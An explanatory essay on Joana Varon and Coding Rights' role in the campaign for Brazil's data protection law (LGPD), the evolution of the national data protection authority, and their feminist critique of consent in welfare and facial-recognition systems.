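# Joana Varon, Coding Rights and Brazil's data protection law (LGPD)

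## The campaign for a Brazilian data protection law

In 2018, Brazil's Congress passed the General Data Protection Law (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais, or LGPD), which governs how companies, public bodies and individuals collect and use information about people. Joana Varon, a Brazilian lawyer and researcher, was among those who publicly argued for it. She founded and directs Coding Rights, a women-run organisation that works on human rights and technology. Coding Rights belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede (roughly, "Rights on the Network Coalition"), a network of civil society and academic organisations that campaigned jointly for the law.

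Varon set up Coding Rights in 2015. It had six full-time employees when IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups, profiled it. Varon told IFEX that the team first researches a technology and its effects on rights, then explains the findings to people outside the field, and only then considers what code built on other values might look like. Coding Rights is best known for explaining its findings, and *Joana Varon*, its page on its director, lists mainly projects that mix activism with art.

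The coalition dates from July 2016. In 2018 and 2019 it had around 30 member organisations, including the consumer associations Idec and Proteste and the media-rights collective Intervozes. It had 51 by June 2022, when it sent a Senate commission its views on regulating AI (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2022).

### What the law does

The LGPD defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data. Processing covers nearly anything done with data, from collection to deletion. A pharmacy's customer register and a ministry's list of benefit recipients both fall under the law. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which include biometric data and data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or sex life.

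A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data, and the law lists ten. These include consent, complying with a legal obligation, carrying out public policy, performing a contract, protecting someone's life, and pursuing the controller's "legitimate interest", provided that the data subject's rights do not outweigh it. Data subjects can ask a controller whether it holds data on them, see the data and have errors corrected. They can also demand that excessive data be deleted, take their data to another provider, learn with whom the controller has shared it, and withdraw consent. Article 20 adds a right to ask for review of automated decisions.

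The law binds the state as well as business, offline as well as online. Article 1 of the official text, Presidência da República's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018), covers legal persons "de direito público ou privado" (under public or private law). The law has exemptions, notably for journalism, public security, national defence and criminal investigation. Before 2018 Brazilians had only partial protection, from the constitutional right to privacy, the consumer code and the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law on internet rights. *Por que o Brasil precisa de uma lei de proteção de dados*, a Congresso em Foco article from early 2018, pointed out that the Marco Civil did not cover data that did not pass through the internet, such as credit card and health plan records.

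Data Privacy Brasil's *Memória da LGPD*, a series of 18 interviews on the law's history, traces the debate to ten years before the vote. The Ministry of Justice ran public consultations in 2010 and 2015. Milton Monti introduced a bill in the Chamber of Deputies in 2012 (no. 4060), and in May 2016 the government sent its own, more protective text (no. 5276), which the Chamber joined to Monti's. The Senate had a competing bill, no. 330 of 2013, which grew out of an inquiry into American spying on Brazilian officials. The Chamber approved its text unanimously on 29 May 2018, and the Senate followed on 10 July. President Michel Temer signed the law on 14 August but vetoed the part that created an authority to enforce it. After several attempts to postpone it, the LGPD took effect on 18 September 2020, and its penalties applied from August 2021.

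### "Your data are you"

In September 2017, with the bills stuck in both houses, the coalition launched a campaign called "Seus Dados São Você" (your data are you). The slogan sums up the argument that companies and public offices increasingly deal with people through the data they hold on them, so whoever can combine, sell or distort those data can change what people get. For example, an insurer quotes a price from a profile, and an employer turns down an applicant because of a record the applicant has never seen. People therefore need control over their data not only to keep secrets but also to enjoy other rights, including the right to health.

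The fullest statement of this came from Danilo Doneda, a jurist at the State University of Rio de Janeiro and one of the main architects of the LGPD. He called personal data a projection of the personality and "nosso corpo eletrônico" (our electronic body), and thought that habeas data should protect it. This constitutional action lets Brazilians see and correct records about themselves, and its name deliberately echoes habeas corpus, which protects the physical body. Doneda also argued against treating data as a free resource, saying that data would be useless to those who collect them if they did not represent an actual person.

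That last argument shows only that the value of personal data depends on their link to someone. It doesn't establish that this person should control them, since a journalist's notes are also about people. The case for control depends more on the other premise, that interference with the data can damage the person's fundamental rights. Doneda had a good case for this premise. Without a law, a person has no right to ask whether abusive data processing led to their being refused a job, and Doneda asked how they would ever find out.

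The idea became orthodox fairly soon. In Cetic.br's *Privacidade e dados pessoais* (2019), the jurist Laura Schertel Mendes explained the LGPD's breadth in the same terms. She argued that because data represent the person in society, any processing may affect the personality, so no data are irrelevant any more. In 2022 Congress made data protection a fundamental right in the constitution. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had proposed that amendment, described personal data as an "extension of the personality" and credited Doneda's thinking at a sitting for Brazil's first National Data Protection Day, recorded in Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026).

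Coding Rights had been making a related point through its project Chupadados ("data sucker"), named after the chupacabra, a creature of Latin American folklore that drinks the blood of goats. Varon explained the joke in Mozilla's *Joana Varon*, saying that people are fond of their devices, which are charming and innovative, but may still be in "an abusive relationship" with them. She and Natasha Felizi conceived the project, whose stories cover the city, the home, the pocket and the body. *DATASUCKER*, Coding Rights' English presentation of it, lists stronger advocacy for data protection in Latin America among the project's aims.

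The best known of them, on period-tracking apps, illustrates the method. Coding Rights listed what such an app asks users to report: drinking, smoking, medication, sex, orgasms, sleep, mood, and the appearance of their skin and stool. In July 2017, two months before the coalition's campaign, Varon compared this with what users get back, which is the dates of their next period and fertile days. Depending on the terms of use, the company may sell the data to advertisers, so that a woman who logs a headache later sees an advertisement for painkillers.

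In the same interview, in Brasil de Fato's *É seguro utilizar aplicativos de monitoramento de ciclo menstrual* (2017), Varon linked the apps' privacy protections to national law. Clue, the most protective app that Coding Rights had examined, came from Germany, and she thought this was no coincidence because Germany had higher standards of data protection. Brazil was a huge market for period-tracking apps but had no such law. One app is weak evidence that laws make products more protective, but the example did illustrate a real gap in Brazilian law.

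### How wide should the law be?

The coalition took its campaign to the 2017 Internet Forum in Rio de Janeiro, an annual meeting on internet governance. The coalition's proposal, Fórum da Internet no Brasil's *Seus dados sao voce*, lists Varon as the confirmed speaker for civil society, but Lucas Teixeira spoke for Coding Rights instead. The account of the speeches comes from the coalition's side, because Barbosa, who summarised them in *Seus Dados São Você* as the panel's rapporteur, belonged to both Intervozes and the coalition. The summary still sets out the opponents' case fully.

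Teixeira began with Chupadados and data that look trivial, such as the details people give when registering at a pharmacy. Companies trade these details and build profiles of people's consumption, behaviour and health. The profiles help determine what people see online and how much they pay for insurance. Teixeira wanted "informational self-determination", meaning that people should know what their information is worth and have legal protection when they choose what to do with it. He also told the audience that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that built psychological profiles of voters, had been fundamental to Donald Trump's victory and to Brexit, though nobody has established this.

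Teixeira's better evidence concerned anonymity. He said that birth date, gender and postcode are enough to identify 87 per cent of US residents, and that 33 bits of information are enough to single out anyone. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 33 bits reduce a population of over eight billion to one. There are some 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date across 80 years of age, while the average American postcode area has fewer than ten thousand residents, so most of them share their combination with nobody. Brazilian postcodes in the larger cities often cover a single street, which should make people there even easier to identify. A company can therefore remove the names from a file and still hold data about identifiable people. If the law protected only data that name someone, it would not cover that file.

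Ana Paula Bialer, of the technology industry group Brasscom, wanted a narrower law. She accepted that individual rights were fundamental, but thought that a law should also protect those who collect data to innovate. She said that only 5 per cent of the data then collected were used, and that they served good purposes such as tracking the Zika epidemic, detecting cancer sooner and reducing food waste. She thought Brazil had relied too heavily on the European model. In her view, collecting data was not necessarily harmful, but using them against the data subject was, so the law should target that risk and hold negligent companies responsible. She asked whether the definitions of personal and anonymous data could allow for intermediate cases, and suggested that the government's bill was perhaps too broad.

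This stems from a disagreement about when the law should step in. Bialer wanted it to act mainly on misuse. But people can rarely see misuse from outside, as Doneda's example of the job applicant shows, so a rule that requires proven harm would leave most misuse unaddressed. Doneda was open to regulating by risk, provided that those who process data were liable for damage regardless of fault, which went well beyond what Bialer had offered.

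Renato Leite Monteiro, a law lecturer at Mackenzie university, said that with modern processing almost any data can count as personal, and that this need not obstruct innovation. The government's bill already addressed risk by providing for impact reports to a regulator. He did not want to rely on trust, because data had leaked even from firms whose core business was storing it. Penalties also mattered, since the Senate bill capped them at about 93,000 reais, while the new European regulation allowed up to 4 per cent of a company's turnover. The panel also argued over consent, which Bialer thought unworkable for devices with no screen.

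Congress mostly adopted the coalition's definition of personal data. The LGPD covers data about anyone "identifiable" and treats anonymised data as personal if someone could reverse the process with reasonable efforts, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The word "reasonable" allows for the shades of grey Bialer described, but Congress did not adopt the narrower scope she wanted.

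### What the campaign can claim

The coalition's members say they helped to make the law. They certainly took part in the process, but it is harder to establish how much they changed. *Personal data protection and access to information* (Santana, Bataglia and Lemos, 2021) traces civil society's participation through the official records of the LGPD and the 2011 law on access to public information.

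The evidence of who influenced the access law is fairly good. A government transparency council that included civil society groups discussed the draft from 2005 to 2009, and its minutes record who asked for what. In March 2009 one member, Transparência Brasil, objected that the draft covered only the federal executive. Other members, including the finance ministry, agreed, and the law that Congress passed covers all branches and levels of government. The request and the result are both on record, though they don't prove that the objection caused the change.

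The record for the LGPD is poorer. Santana and colleagues counted two hearings in 2015, twelve in 2016, five in 2017 and two in 2018, while the coalition itself spoke of eleven hearings and two large seminars in the Chamber. Santana and colleagues found no civil society speakers in 2015. Intervozes and Idec spoke in late 2016, and two more civil society speakers appeared in 2017, one of them expressly for the coalition. Such groups did not attend regularly until 2018. Three of the 23 speakers at the Senate hearing of 26 June came from coalition members. The coalition also had someone at each of the four later hearings on the provisional measure (a presidential decree awaiting approval by Congress) that created the enforcement authority.

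Santana and colleagues read the rise in attendance as a sign that the coalition had succeeded in pooling the efforts of separate groups. They may be right, but the rise came late. The Chamber had approved its text four weeks before the Senate hearing, and the Senate did not change its substance, so the hearings at which the coalition was most visible cannot explain what the law says. If the coalition shaped the text, it did so earlier and mostly out of public view. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Proteção de dados pessoais no Brasil* (2018) describes a final round of meetings in which the various sectors negotiated until they agreed. Attendance lists for public hearings do not record such meetings, and the eleven coalition letters and notes that Santana and colleagues also examined show what the coalition wanted but not what it obtained.

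Just before Christmas 2017, the Temer government informally circulated a draft that, according to Congresso em Foco, exempted public bodies, weakened the definitions of consent and anonymous data, and dropped the passage on data subjects' rights. Five months later the Chamber passed a text that bound the state and kept those rights. The coalition had pushed for these protections, but it was not alone. The draft also worried companies, and according to the study, Brasscom itself came to sign joint letters with the coalition. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, and the European regulation began to apply on 25 May, four days before the Chamber's vote. The coalition had cited the regulation's start date since 2017 as a reason for Brazil to hurry. The campaign seems to have helped keep a strong text available until events made it attractive, though this is a judgement rather than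 a finding.

Coding Rights' own contribution is even harder to identify. Santana and colleagues mention neither Coding Rights nor Varon, and the coalition speakers they name at the 2018 Senate hearing came from Intervozes, Idec and Proteste. The work that can be attributed separately to Coding Rights was aimed at the public and other activists: Chupadados, Varon's interviews, Teixeira's speech in Rio, and Radar Legislativo, a platform that Seed Alliance's *Coding Rights* describes as announcing every new bill on digital rights in Congress. Bruna Martins dos Santos followed data protection bills for Radar Legislativo as a policy analyst at Coding Rights, according to the programme of the Fórum da Internet no Brasil (2019). Coding Rights may well have contributed to the coalition's letters and to the negotiations in the Chamber, but the coalition did both under a common name, and no clause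 of the LGPD can be traced to Coding Rights rather than to the coalition as a whole.

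## An independent authority to enforce the law

Temer's veto left Brazil with data protection rules and penalties but nobody to apply them. The coalition wanted an authority that the government could not control, because the government itself holds some of the largest collections of personal data in the country. Data protection authorities began as a check on government. The German state of Hesse set up the first one, a commissioner who supervised how the public administration processed people's data by computer (Bezerra, 2019, *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*).

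An authority can be independent in some respects and not in others. Its directors may decide cases freely, for example, while a minister controls their budget. Its independence depends on who appoints and removes the directors, where its money comes from, whether it has its own staff, and whether it can investigate the state. Brazil went through three designs within a year. Congress passed the first in July 2018, and Temer issued the second as provisional measure 869 in December 2018. Congress then turned that measure into the third, Law 13.853, which President Jair Bolsonaro signed in July 2019.

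### The veto

Congress had planned the authority as an *autarquia*, a legal person separate from the ministries and not subject to any minister's orders. Brazil's telecoms and energy regulators have the same form. Temer vetoed the whole chapter, articles 55 to 59, solely because, in his view, members of Congress had overstepped by creating the authority themselves. Under article 61 of the constitution, only the president may propose laws that create public bodies, and article 37 requires a specific law for each autarquia. JOTA's *PLC 53/18* (2018), which gives the reasons for each veto, lists seven government bodies that supported this one, including the Justice Ministry and the central bank.

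This objection concerns who may propose an authority, not how independent it may be. Temer could have proposed the same design himself, and Bolsonaro did much the same in 2022. The constitution therefore explains the delay, but not why the authority that followed was weaker.

Temer also vetoed the power to suspend or ban a controller's data processing, because he thought these penalties could disrupt the financial system. Congress restored them in 2019, overriding Bolsonaro's veto.

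### Three designs

Temer issued measure 869 on 27 December 2018, five days before his term ended. It placed the ANPD within the presidency, with "autonomia técnica" (technical autonomy) and no increase in spending, according to the text published by ConJur (2023). Congress changed much of this in 2019 but left the authority within the presidency for the time being.

| | Congress's text, July 2018 | Measure 869, December 2018 | Law 13.853, July 2019 |
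|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Autarquia linked to the Justice Ministry | Part of the presidency | Part of the presidency, with a review after two years |
| Directors | Fixed terms and tenure, under the rules for regulatory agencies | Four-year terms; the president appoints alone | Four-year terms; the president appoints with Senate approval |
| Budget | Financial autonomy | No new spending | No new spending; new posts depend on the annual budget |
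| Staff | Rules for regulatory agencies | Posts from other federal bodies | Posts from other federal bodies |
| Power over the state | Express power to demand reports from public bodies | General power to request information | Express power to demand reports and carry out audits |

Directors had more protection under measure 869 than the table suggests. They could lose their seats only through resignation, a final court conviction or disciplinary proceedings before a panel of tenured civil servants, according to Congresso Nacional's *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019* (2019), the report by the measure's rapporteur, Orlando Silva. However, the president's chief of staff opened the proceedings, and the president could suspend the director during them and decided the outcome, so a determined president could probably still remove a director.

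Law 13.853 let the president suspend a director only if the panel recommended it, and gave the Senate a say in appointments. In practice the Senate did little to limit the president's choices. It approved all of the first five directors Bolsonaro chose in 2020, including three from the military.

### What the coalition told Congress

A joint committee of deputies and senators held hearings on measure 869 in April 2019. In *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, her slides for the 9 April hearing, Barbosa objected above all to the authority's subordination to the presidency. The ANPD would have to supervise companies and the state on equal terms, and an office that answers to the president's chief of staff can hardly do that. She quoted the EU's Court of Justice, which had held that the mere risk of political influence is enough to hinder an authority's independence. She also warned of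 a commercial cost, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and the independence of a country's authority is part of that assessment. In South America, only Argentina and Uruguay had qualified.

Business could agree with much of this. Barbosa took some of her criteria from a study by the National Confederation of Industry, which testified on the same day. She also conceded that the central question was how the authority would work, not where it sat. On the budget, she worried that an authority with no new money would struggle to hire specialists, which would affect everything else it did.

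She then listed powers that the ANPD had lost. Under Congress's text, the ANPD could demand a specific report from any public body on how it processed data. It could also make rules for impact reports, in which a controller describes the risks of its processing and how it will reduce them. Temer's measure contained neither power in those words, and Barbosa concluded that it had become almost impossible to demand impact reports.

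This was somewhat overstated. Under article 29, the ANPD could still ask public bodies at any time for details of their processing. It also had a general power to make rules, and other articles of the LGPD allowed it to ask for impact reports. But a ministry that does not want to answer can dispute a general power more easily than an express one, so Barbosa was right to want the express powers back. Congress restored both in Law 13.853.

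Renata Mielli coordinated a national forum for media democracy that belonged to the coalition. Her slides for 10 April, *Tratamento de dados pela Administração Pública e Proteção de dados*, dealt with the state's own databases. She recalled the Temer government's attempt to exempt the state from the law, and said that apart from the authority, no part of the LGPD had received more vetoes than the chapter on public bodies.

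The LGPD forbids public bodies from giving private entities personal data from their databases, with some exceptions. Congress had allowed a transfer if a law provided for it and a contract or similar agreement covered it. Temer vetoed this exception because the state pays salaries and many benefits through private banks, often under rules set by regulation rather than statute. His measure restored the exception but replaced "and" with "or", so a contract alone was enough. It also allowed transfers wherever a data protection officer had been appointed. The LGPD requires controllers to appoint one anyway, so this exception, read literally, would have allowed almost any transfer.

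Temer's concern about payrolls was valid, but an exception for payments would have addressed it. In 2019 Congress dropped the exception for data protection officers but kept the "or". Another of Temer's vetoes seems to rest on a misreading. Congress had barred public bodies from sharing the data of people who file access-to-information requests, but Temer defended the veto as if the clause banned sharing personal data in general, including social security records.

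Mielli also discussed the LGPD's exemption for public security and related fields, stressing that Congress had never meant it to be total. Article 4 provides for a separate law for these fields, which must keep to what is proportionate and strictly necessary and respect due process and data subjects' rights. In the meantime, the ANPD would issue opinions on such processing and had to request impact reports from those responsible. Companies could take part only if a public body supervised them and the ANPD was notified, and they could never process a whole database.

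Measure 869 removed the opinions, the impact reports and the notice, and let state-controlled companies process entire databases. Congress reversed most of this, but the separate law did not yet exist when the LGPD took effect in 2020. The ANPD could therefore do little more about police databases than ask questions and give advice.

Barbosa and Mielli spoke for the whole coalition. The Congresso Nacional's speaker lists for the two days, *Resultado da 3ª Reunião da CMMPV 869/2018* (2019) and *Resultado da 4ª Reunião da CMMPV 869/2018* (2019), include nobody from Coding Rights.

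### Cost and speed

The Planning Ministry (Ministério do Planejamento) made the government's case in the memorandum that accompanied the measure, *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (2018). It argued that Brazil could have an authority quickly and at no extra cost, with other federal bodies supplying posts already in their budgets. The ministry said that the veto had created great legal uncertainty and that the ANPD had to be fully working by the time the LGPD took effect. It added that fixed terms would protect the directors' technical autonomy even inside the presidency.

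Speed was a good reason to use a provisional measure, which takes effect at once. Companies needed someone to tell them what the law required, and an ordinary bill might have taken years. But speed did not justify putting the ANPD inside the presidency, since a provisional measure could also have proposed an autarquia. The government did not keep its promise of speed either. The ANPD started work only when Bolsonaro appointed its first president on 5 November 2020, nearly two years after the measure and seven weeks after the LGPD had taken effect.

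The argument about cost is harder to dismiss, because a cheap authority is better than none, but the authority still needs people to do its work. The Chamber of Deputies' budget analysts pointed out in *Nota Técnica nº 02/2019* (2019) that new structures need many kinds of resources to function, while the measure expressly ruled out any increase in spending. The ANPD got 36 posts but no permanent staff. Everyone who worked there was on loan from another public body, and the presidency provided the budget, equipment and contracts.

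Speaking for Coding Rights in July 2019, after Bolsonaro had signed the law, Bruna Martins dos Santos told Brasil de Fato that it was important to have the ANPD, even with its limits. People could now take an unresolved complaint about a controller to the ANPD, which could also demand reports from public bodies. But she said an authority needs financial, functional and decision-making autonomy, and Bolsonaro had granted only the last, which left the ANPD "capenga" (lame). It might become an autarquia after two years, if the executive agreed.

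This judgement was milder than Barbosa's in April, but by then Congress had addressed several of the coalition's objections. Santos's position also seems more sensible, because refusing a weak authority would have left the LGPD with no enforcer, and strengthening the ANPD later proved easier than creating it.

### How the authority has worked

In early 2021 the ANPD was preparing rules on security incidents, such as leaks and break-ins, and asked when a controller should be exempt from reporting one. Varon and Rafaella Nunes, a cybersecurity consultant, answered in Coding Rights' *Regulamentação de notificação de incidentes de segurança* (2021) that there should be no exemptions. The LGPD requires a report only if an incident may cause relevant risk or harm, and they argued that the controller should not decide this, because it has the strongest interest in denying the harm. They wanted the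 ANPD to decide instead, using a scale of risks that it would draw up from the reports.

They also wanted controllers to inform the people affected by every incident, though a periodic summary would be enough for minor incidents that were already over. They wanted employees, customers and journalists to be able to report hidden incidents anonymously. They said that anyone concerned that the ANPD would be overwhelmed by reports should provide data to support that concern.

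The argument about conflicts of interest is strong. But the proposal assumed an authority that could review and classify every security incident in Brazil, and the ANPD had 36 posts. The ANPD's 2024 regulation followed the proposal only in part. Controllers have three days to notify the ANPD and the people affected, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), but they still make the first assessment of the risk themselves.

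In the meantime the ANPD's legal status moved towards what Congress had wanted in 2018. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) gives the official acts:

- **June 2022:** Bolsonaro's provisional measure 1.124 made the ANPD an autarquia. Congress confirmed this in October with Law 14.460.
- **January 2023:** A decree moved its formal link from the presidency to the Justice Ministry.
- **September 2025:** Provisional measure 1.317 made it a regulatory agency and changed its name from Autoridade to Agência. Congress confirmed this in February 2026 with Law 15.352.

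*Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026) now grants the ANPD functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy. Its directors serve five years instead of four. It can audit public bodies, demand reports from them and regulate impact reports. It can also fine companies up to 2 per cent of their revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction. Since 2025 it has also been responsible for protecting children online.

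The ANPD gained its status long before it had a proper staff. In 2024 the government authorised the agency to hire 213 temporary workers, whom the government expected to start in 2026. Law 15.352 created the ANPD's first permanent career, with 200 specialist posts. The annexes in Diário Oficial da União (2026) show that the government gave up 797 vacant clerical posts elsewhere to create 218 at the ANPD, including these 200. It could perhaps have staffed the agency properly in the same way years earlier.

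The staff shortage has affected the ANPD's enforcement and regulatory work. It concluded three sanction proceedings in 2023, after an average of 474 days, and six in 2024, after an average of 609 days. In 2025 it concluded none and finished neither of the two regulatory projects it had planned to publish. By then it had been an autarquia for three years, but legal independence did little to make up for the lack of staff. Of the coalition's warnings in 2019, the one about money has held up best.

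Barbosa's main worry was whether the ANPD would act against the state, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2024 it sanctioned the INSS, the federal social security institute, for failing to tell people about a security incident that affected them. The case also supports Varon and Nunes, since a controller had kept quiet. But the ANPD had left the presidency by then, so the case doesn't show whether it would have imposed the sanction while still part of it.

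### Orders on AI

The ANPD's best-known intervention came the same year. On 26 June 2024 Meta introduced a privacy policy that allowed it to train generative AI on public posts by Brazilian users of Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of delay. It found that Meta probably had no valid legal basis, had told users too little, had made it needlessly hard to object, and was processing children's data without proper safeguards.

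The order lasted two months. On 30 August the ANPD lifted it in return for a compliance plan. The plan required Meta to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler form for objecting, and exclude the data of under-18s until the ANPD reached a final decision. Meta could still train on the public posts of adults who did not object. The case is good evidence that even a small authority can act quickly against a very large company. It is weaker evidence that the ANPD is independent of the government, which had no obvious reason to protect Meta.

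Since then the ANPD has concentrated on biometric data. It carried out 27 inspection activities on facial recognition under its plan for 2024 and 2025, especially on systems that scan large numbers of people in places open to the public. It also investigated biometrics in football stadiums. Artificial intelligence is also one of its four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to Brownpipe's *Nova agenda regulatória da ANPD para 2026-2027*.

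The ANPD's most notable order of this period concerned World, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. World had been paying Brazilians in cryptocurrency for their scans. In 2025 the ANPD told the company behind World to stop offering money for biometric data, as Biometric Update's *Brazil data regulator gets agency status just in time for age verification* reports. The agency reasoned that people who need the money may not be free to refuse.

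## Consent and its limits

The ANPD's reasoning about World was a narrower version of an argument Varon had already made with Paz Peña, an independent researcher in Chile. They set it out in *Consent to our Data Bodies* (2019), a study for Coding Rights, and applied it to anti-poverty programmes in *Artificial intelligence and consent* (2021).

Peña and Varon use the term "data body" for the data that represent a person, treated as an extension of the body. The subtitle of the Portuguese version of their paper, *Consentimento* (2019), includes the phrase "nossos corpos como dados" (our bodies as data). The idea resembles Doneda's "electronic body", but Peña and Varon ask whether people can have the control over their data that Doneda wanted for them.

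They argue that consent is valid only if the person could have refused, and that people who depend on a dominant platform or a state benefit cannot refuse. With AI, people also don't know what they are agreeing to, because nobody can foresee what will happen to the data. They conclude that individual consent often legitimises data processing without protecting the person.

*The Ability to Say NO On the Internet* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes the 2019 study as a "critical provocation" rather than a recipe. The 2021 article does propose a remedy, so it is fair to ask how the argument would work as law.

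### The power to refuse

Consent matters morally because it can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. This is true of sex, and Peña and Varon think it is equally true of using someone's data. They draw on feminist writers who object that the law treats consent as the act of a free and rational individual, whatever her circumstances. One of them, Sara Ahmed, describes being subordinate as being "deprived of no".

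The 2019 study compares the conditions that feminists set for consent to acts on the body with those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

| Consent to acts on the body | Consent to data processing under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Active | Unambiguous, through an affirmative act |
| Clear | Intelligible, in plain language |
| Informed | Informed |
| Specific | Specific, distinguishable from other matters |
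| Freely given | Freely given |
| Reversible | Easy to withdraw, but earlier processing stays lawful |
| Continuing | No equivalent |
| Mutual | No equivalent |
| Based on equal power | No equivalent |
| Takes account of historical and social structures | No equivalent |
| Adapted to context | The same norms for everyone |

Peña and Varon add that the conditions in the first column call for a series of actions, whereas online users have to express them all with a single click on "agree". Most of the comparison also applies to Brazil. The LGPD also requires consent to be free, informed, unambiguous and for a specific purpose, and lets people withdraw it at any time.

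Mutual consent is hard to define when one party is a ministry. Continuing consent is a more practical demand, because a controller may use data for years after one click, and under the law it is up to the data subject to remember and object. Congress could require controllers to ask again at intervals, though people already tired of consent requests would then get more of them.

The table is somewhat unfair to the GDPR on equal power. The GDPR's preamble says that consent should not be a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly if the controller is a public authority. The LGPD has no such passage, and its Article 9 even accepts that a controller may make data processing a condition for a service or for exercising a right, provided it tells people so prominently. The criticism therefore fits the LGPD better than the GDPR, on which Peña and Varon based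 their comparison.

Still, a strict requirement of equal power would invalidate almost all consent, including a patient's consent to surgery. Peña and Varon themselves cite Melissa Gira Grant's observation that sex workers consent, for legitimate reasons, to things they don't want to do. So consent can be valid without desire, and probably without equality. A weaker, more workable test is whether refusing would deprive people of something they cannot reasonably do without, and this is enough to support the rest of the argument.

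### Welfare in exchange for data

Peña and Varon first applied the argument to platforms. A few companies own the main messaging and social networks, so people who reject their terms are excluded to some degree. Someone on a low income whose mobile plan covers only WhatsApp may have no other chat app to choose.

The argument applies more strongly to the state, which is often the only provider of a benefit. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in 2019 of "digital welfare states", where governments use data systems to identify, score, monitor and punish people who receive benefits. Varon and Peña looked for such systems in Latin America and gave two main examples of what they call forced consent.

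Colombia's SISBÉN system scores individuals to determine who may receive social benefits. It relies on surveys, and people had to agree to let the state share their answers with other databases or risk losing their benefits. Varon and Peña take this account from a 2020 study by López, who also described a contract to analyse the data. The Colombian company chosen for the contract was to serve the state while receiving training from MIT experts and a database large enough to experiment on. People who answered survey questions about their poverty were thus also helping to build a data analysis industry.

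Chile's Alerta Niñez combines surveys with other government databases to estimate which children and adolescents are likely to suffer violations of their rights. Families had to sign a letter of acceptance to receive the programme's benefits, without clear information about how the government would use their data. A sample letter for refusing included a statement that the family had decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service".

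The Colombian example fits the argument well. The Chilean one is less clear, because families could refuse, even if the letter made them feel irresponsible, and those who did gave up the programme's own support. Refusing may also have achieved little, since a letter turning down a service does not obviously remove a child's records from the other databases.

A state cannot pay a benefit to poor families without knowing their income, so nobody can have a right to refuse all data collection and still receive the money. Varon and Peña do not address this difficulty. But it justifies collecting only the data needed to decide the claim. It doesn't justify making the benefit depend on further sharing, as in Colombia. A rule against such conditions would remove much of the coercion.

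Varon and Peña rely on López's study and Chilean government guidelines, and report no interviews with recipients. They acknowledge, citing the anthropologist Payal Arora, that little research exists on how marginalised people in the Global South see privacy. Some recipients may care more about a quick payment than about who sees their data. That would not make their consent free, but it would matter a good deal for any remedy proposed on their behalf.

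Some objections to Alerta Niñez have nothing to do with consent. Chilean children's rights groups said it imposed one cultural norm and stigmatised Indigenous, migrant and poor families. If they are right, the system would be wrong even with every family's free consent. Varon and Peña accept this, and say the first question should be whether to build such a system at all.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

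Even people who are free to refuse need to know what they are agreeing to. Peña and Varon cite a readability test of around 500 contracts from popular American websites, which found 99 per cent unreadable. Better drafting could fix that, but it would not help where the controller doesn't know what it will do with the data or what a model will infer from them. Companies also have an incentive to leave future uses open.

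Fico and Nobrega (2022), in *The Brazilian Data Protection Law for LGBTQIA+ People*, report that researchers have predicted people's political orientation and substance use from their online traces, and their emotional states from the way they type. They also imagine a social network that wants to target advertisements by ethnicity. The network needs one of the LGPD's legal bases for sensitive data if it infers a user's ethnicity from location data. But if it uses the location to choose the advertisement directly, without recording an ethnicity, it can argue that the ordinary rules apply.

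Uncertainty alone does not invalidate consent. Surgical patients don't know how an operation will turn out, but they know what kinds of outcome to expect. Someone who agrees to the use of their data for "improving our services" doesn't know what kinds of use to expect. The LGPD already makes such generic authorisations void, so part of the problem is enforcement. The problem in Fico and Nobrega's example is harder to solve, because even if the network's purpose were described accurately, users would still not realise that it was sorting them by ethnicity.

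### Facial recognition in Brazilian public services

In Silva and Varon's *Reconhecimento facial no setor público e identidades trans* (2021), Coding Rights looked for similar problems in Brazil. Varon and Mariah Rafaela Silva, a researcher and LGBT rights activist, studied how the federal government used facial recognition to verify people's identity and how this could affect trans people. They sent freedom of information requests to federal bodies, interviewed five trans activists, and circulated an online questionnaire in trans activist groups.

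The questionnaire drew 22 responses, with 21 people answering most questions. Of these, 19 thought the technology could work in a transphobic way, 20 feared it could expose them to embarrassment, and 14 opposed its wide use for identification. Silva and Varon state that the figures are not statistically representative. The questionnaire recorded what a small group of activists feared and did not measure how often the systems fail.

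The information requests produced more solid findings. Serpro, the federal data processing company, sold two services that compared a person's face with the photographs in the national driving licence database, which held about 76 million licences in November 2019. Private companies could also buy the services, but Serpro said they received only a result, such as a similarity score, and never had direct access to the database.

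Silva and Varon objected that drivers had handed over their photographs to get a licence, not to supply a commercial identity service. This objection is better understood as one about purpose, though they presented it partly as a lack of consent. People cannot get a licence without a photograph, so asking for their consent would have added little. The LGPD also allows controllers to process biometric data without consent to prevent fraud in electronic identification. Even so, the law requires the new use to be compatible with the original purpose, and drivers had good reason to expect to be told about the new use.

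Later events support the point about unforeseeable uses, though they did not depend on AI. In June 2020 The Intercept Brasil reported that the federal intelligence agency, ABIN, had requested the photographs and data of every licence holder. Serpro told Coding Rights that the authorisation had since been revoked. It also said that once the traffic department authorises access, it draws up a commercial proposal without assessing the customer's purposes.

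The social security institute, INSS, tested facial recognition on about 300,000 beneficiaries, who must regularly prove that they are still alive. In a first trial in 2019, the system validated only 64.32 per cent of attempts. In the later pilot, 70.89 per cent of the people who opened the service completed the check, 24.57 per cent never did the facial recognition, and 4.53 per cent failed it. Silva and Varon asked who made up the "almost 30 per cent" without a successful result. Most of them had not tried the facial recognition, and about 6 per cent of those who tried it failed. That failure rate is still high for a pension system, since 300,000 attempts would produce about 18,000 failures.

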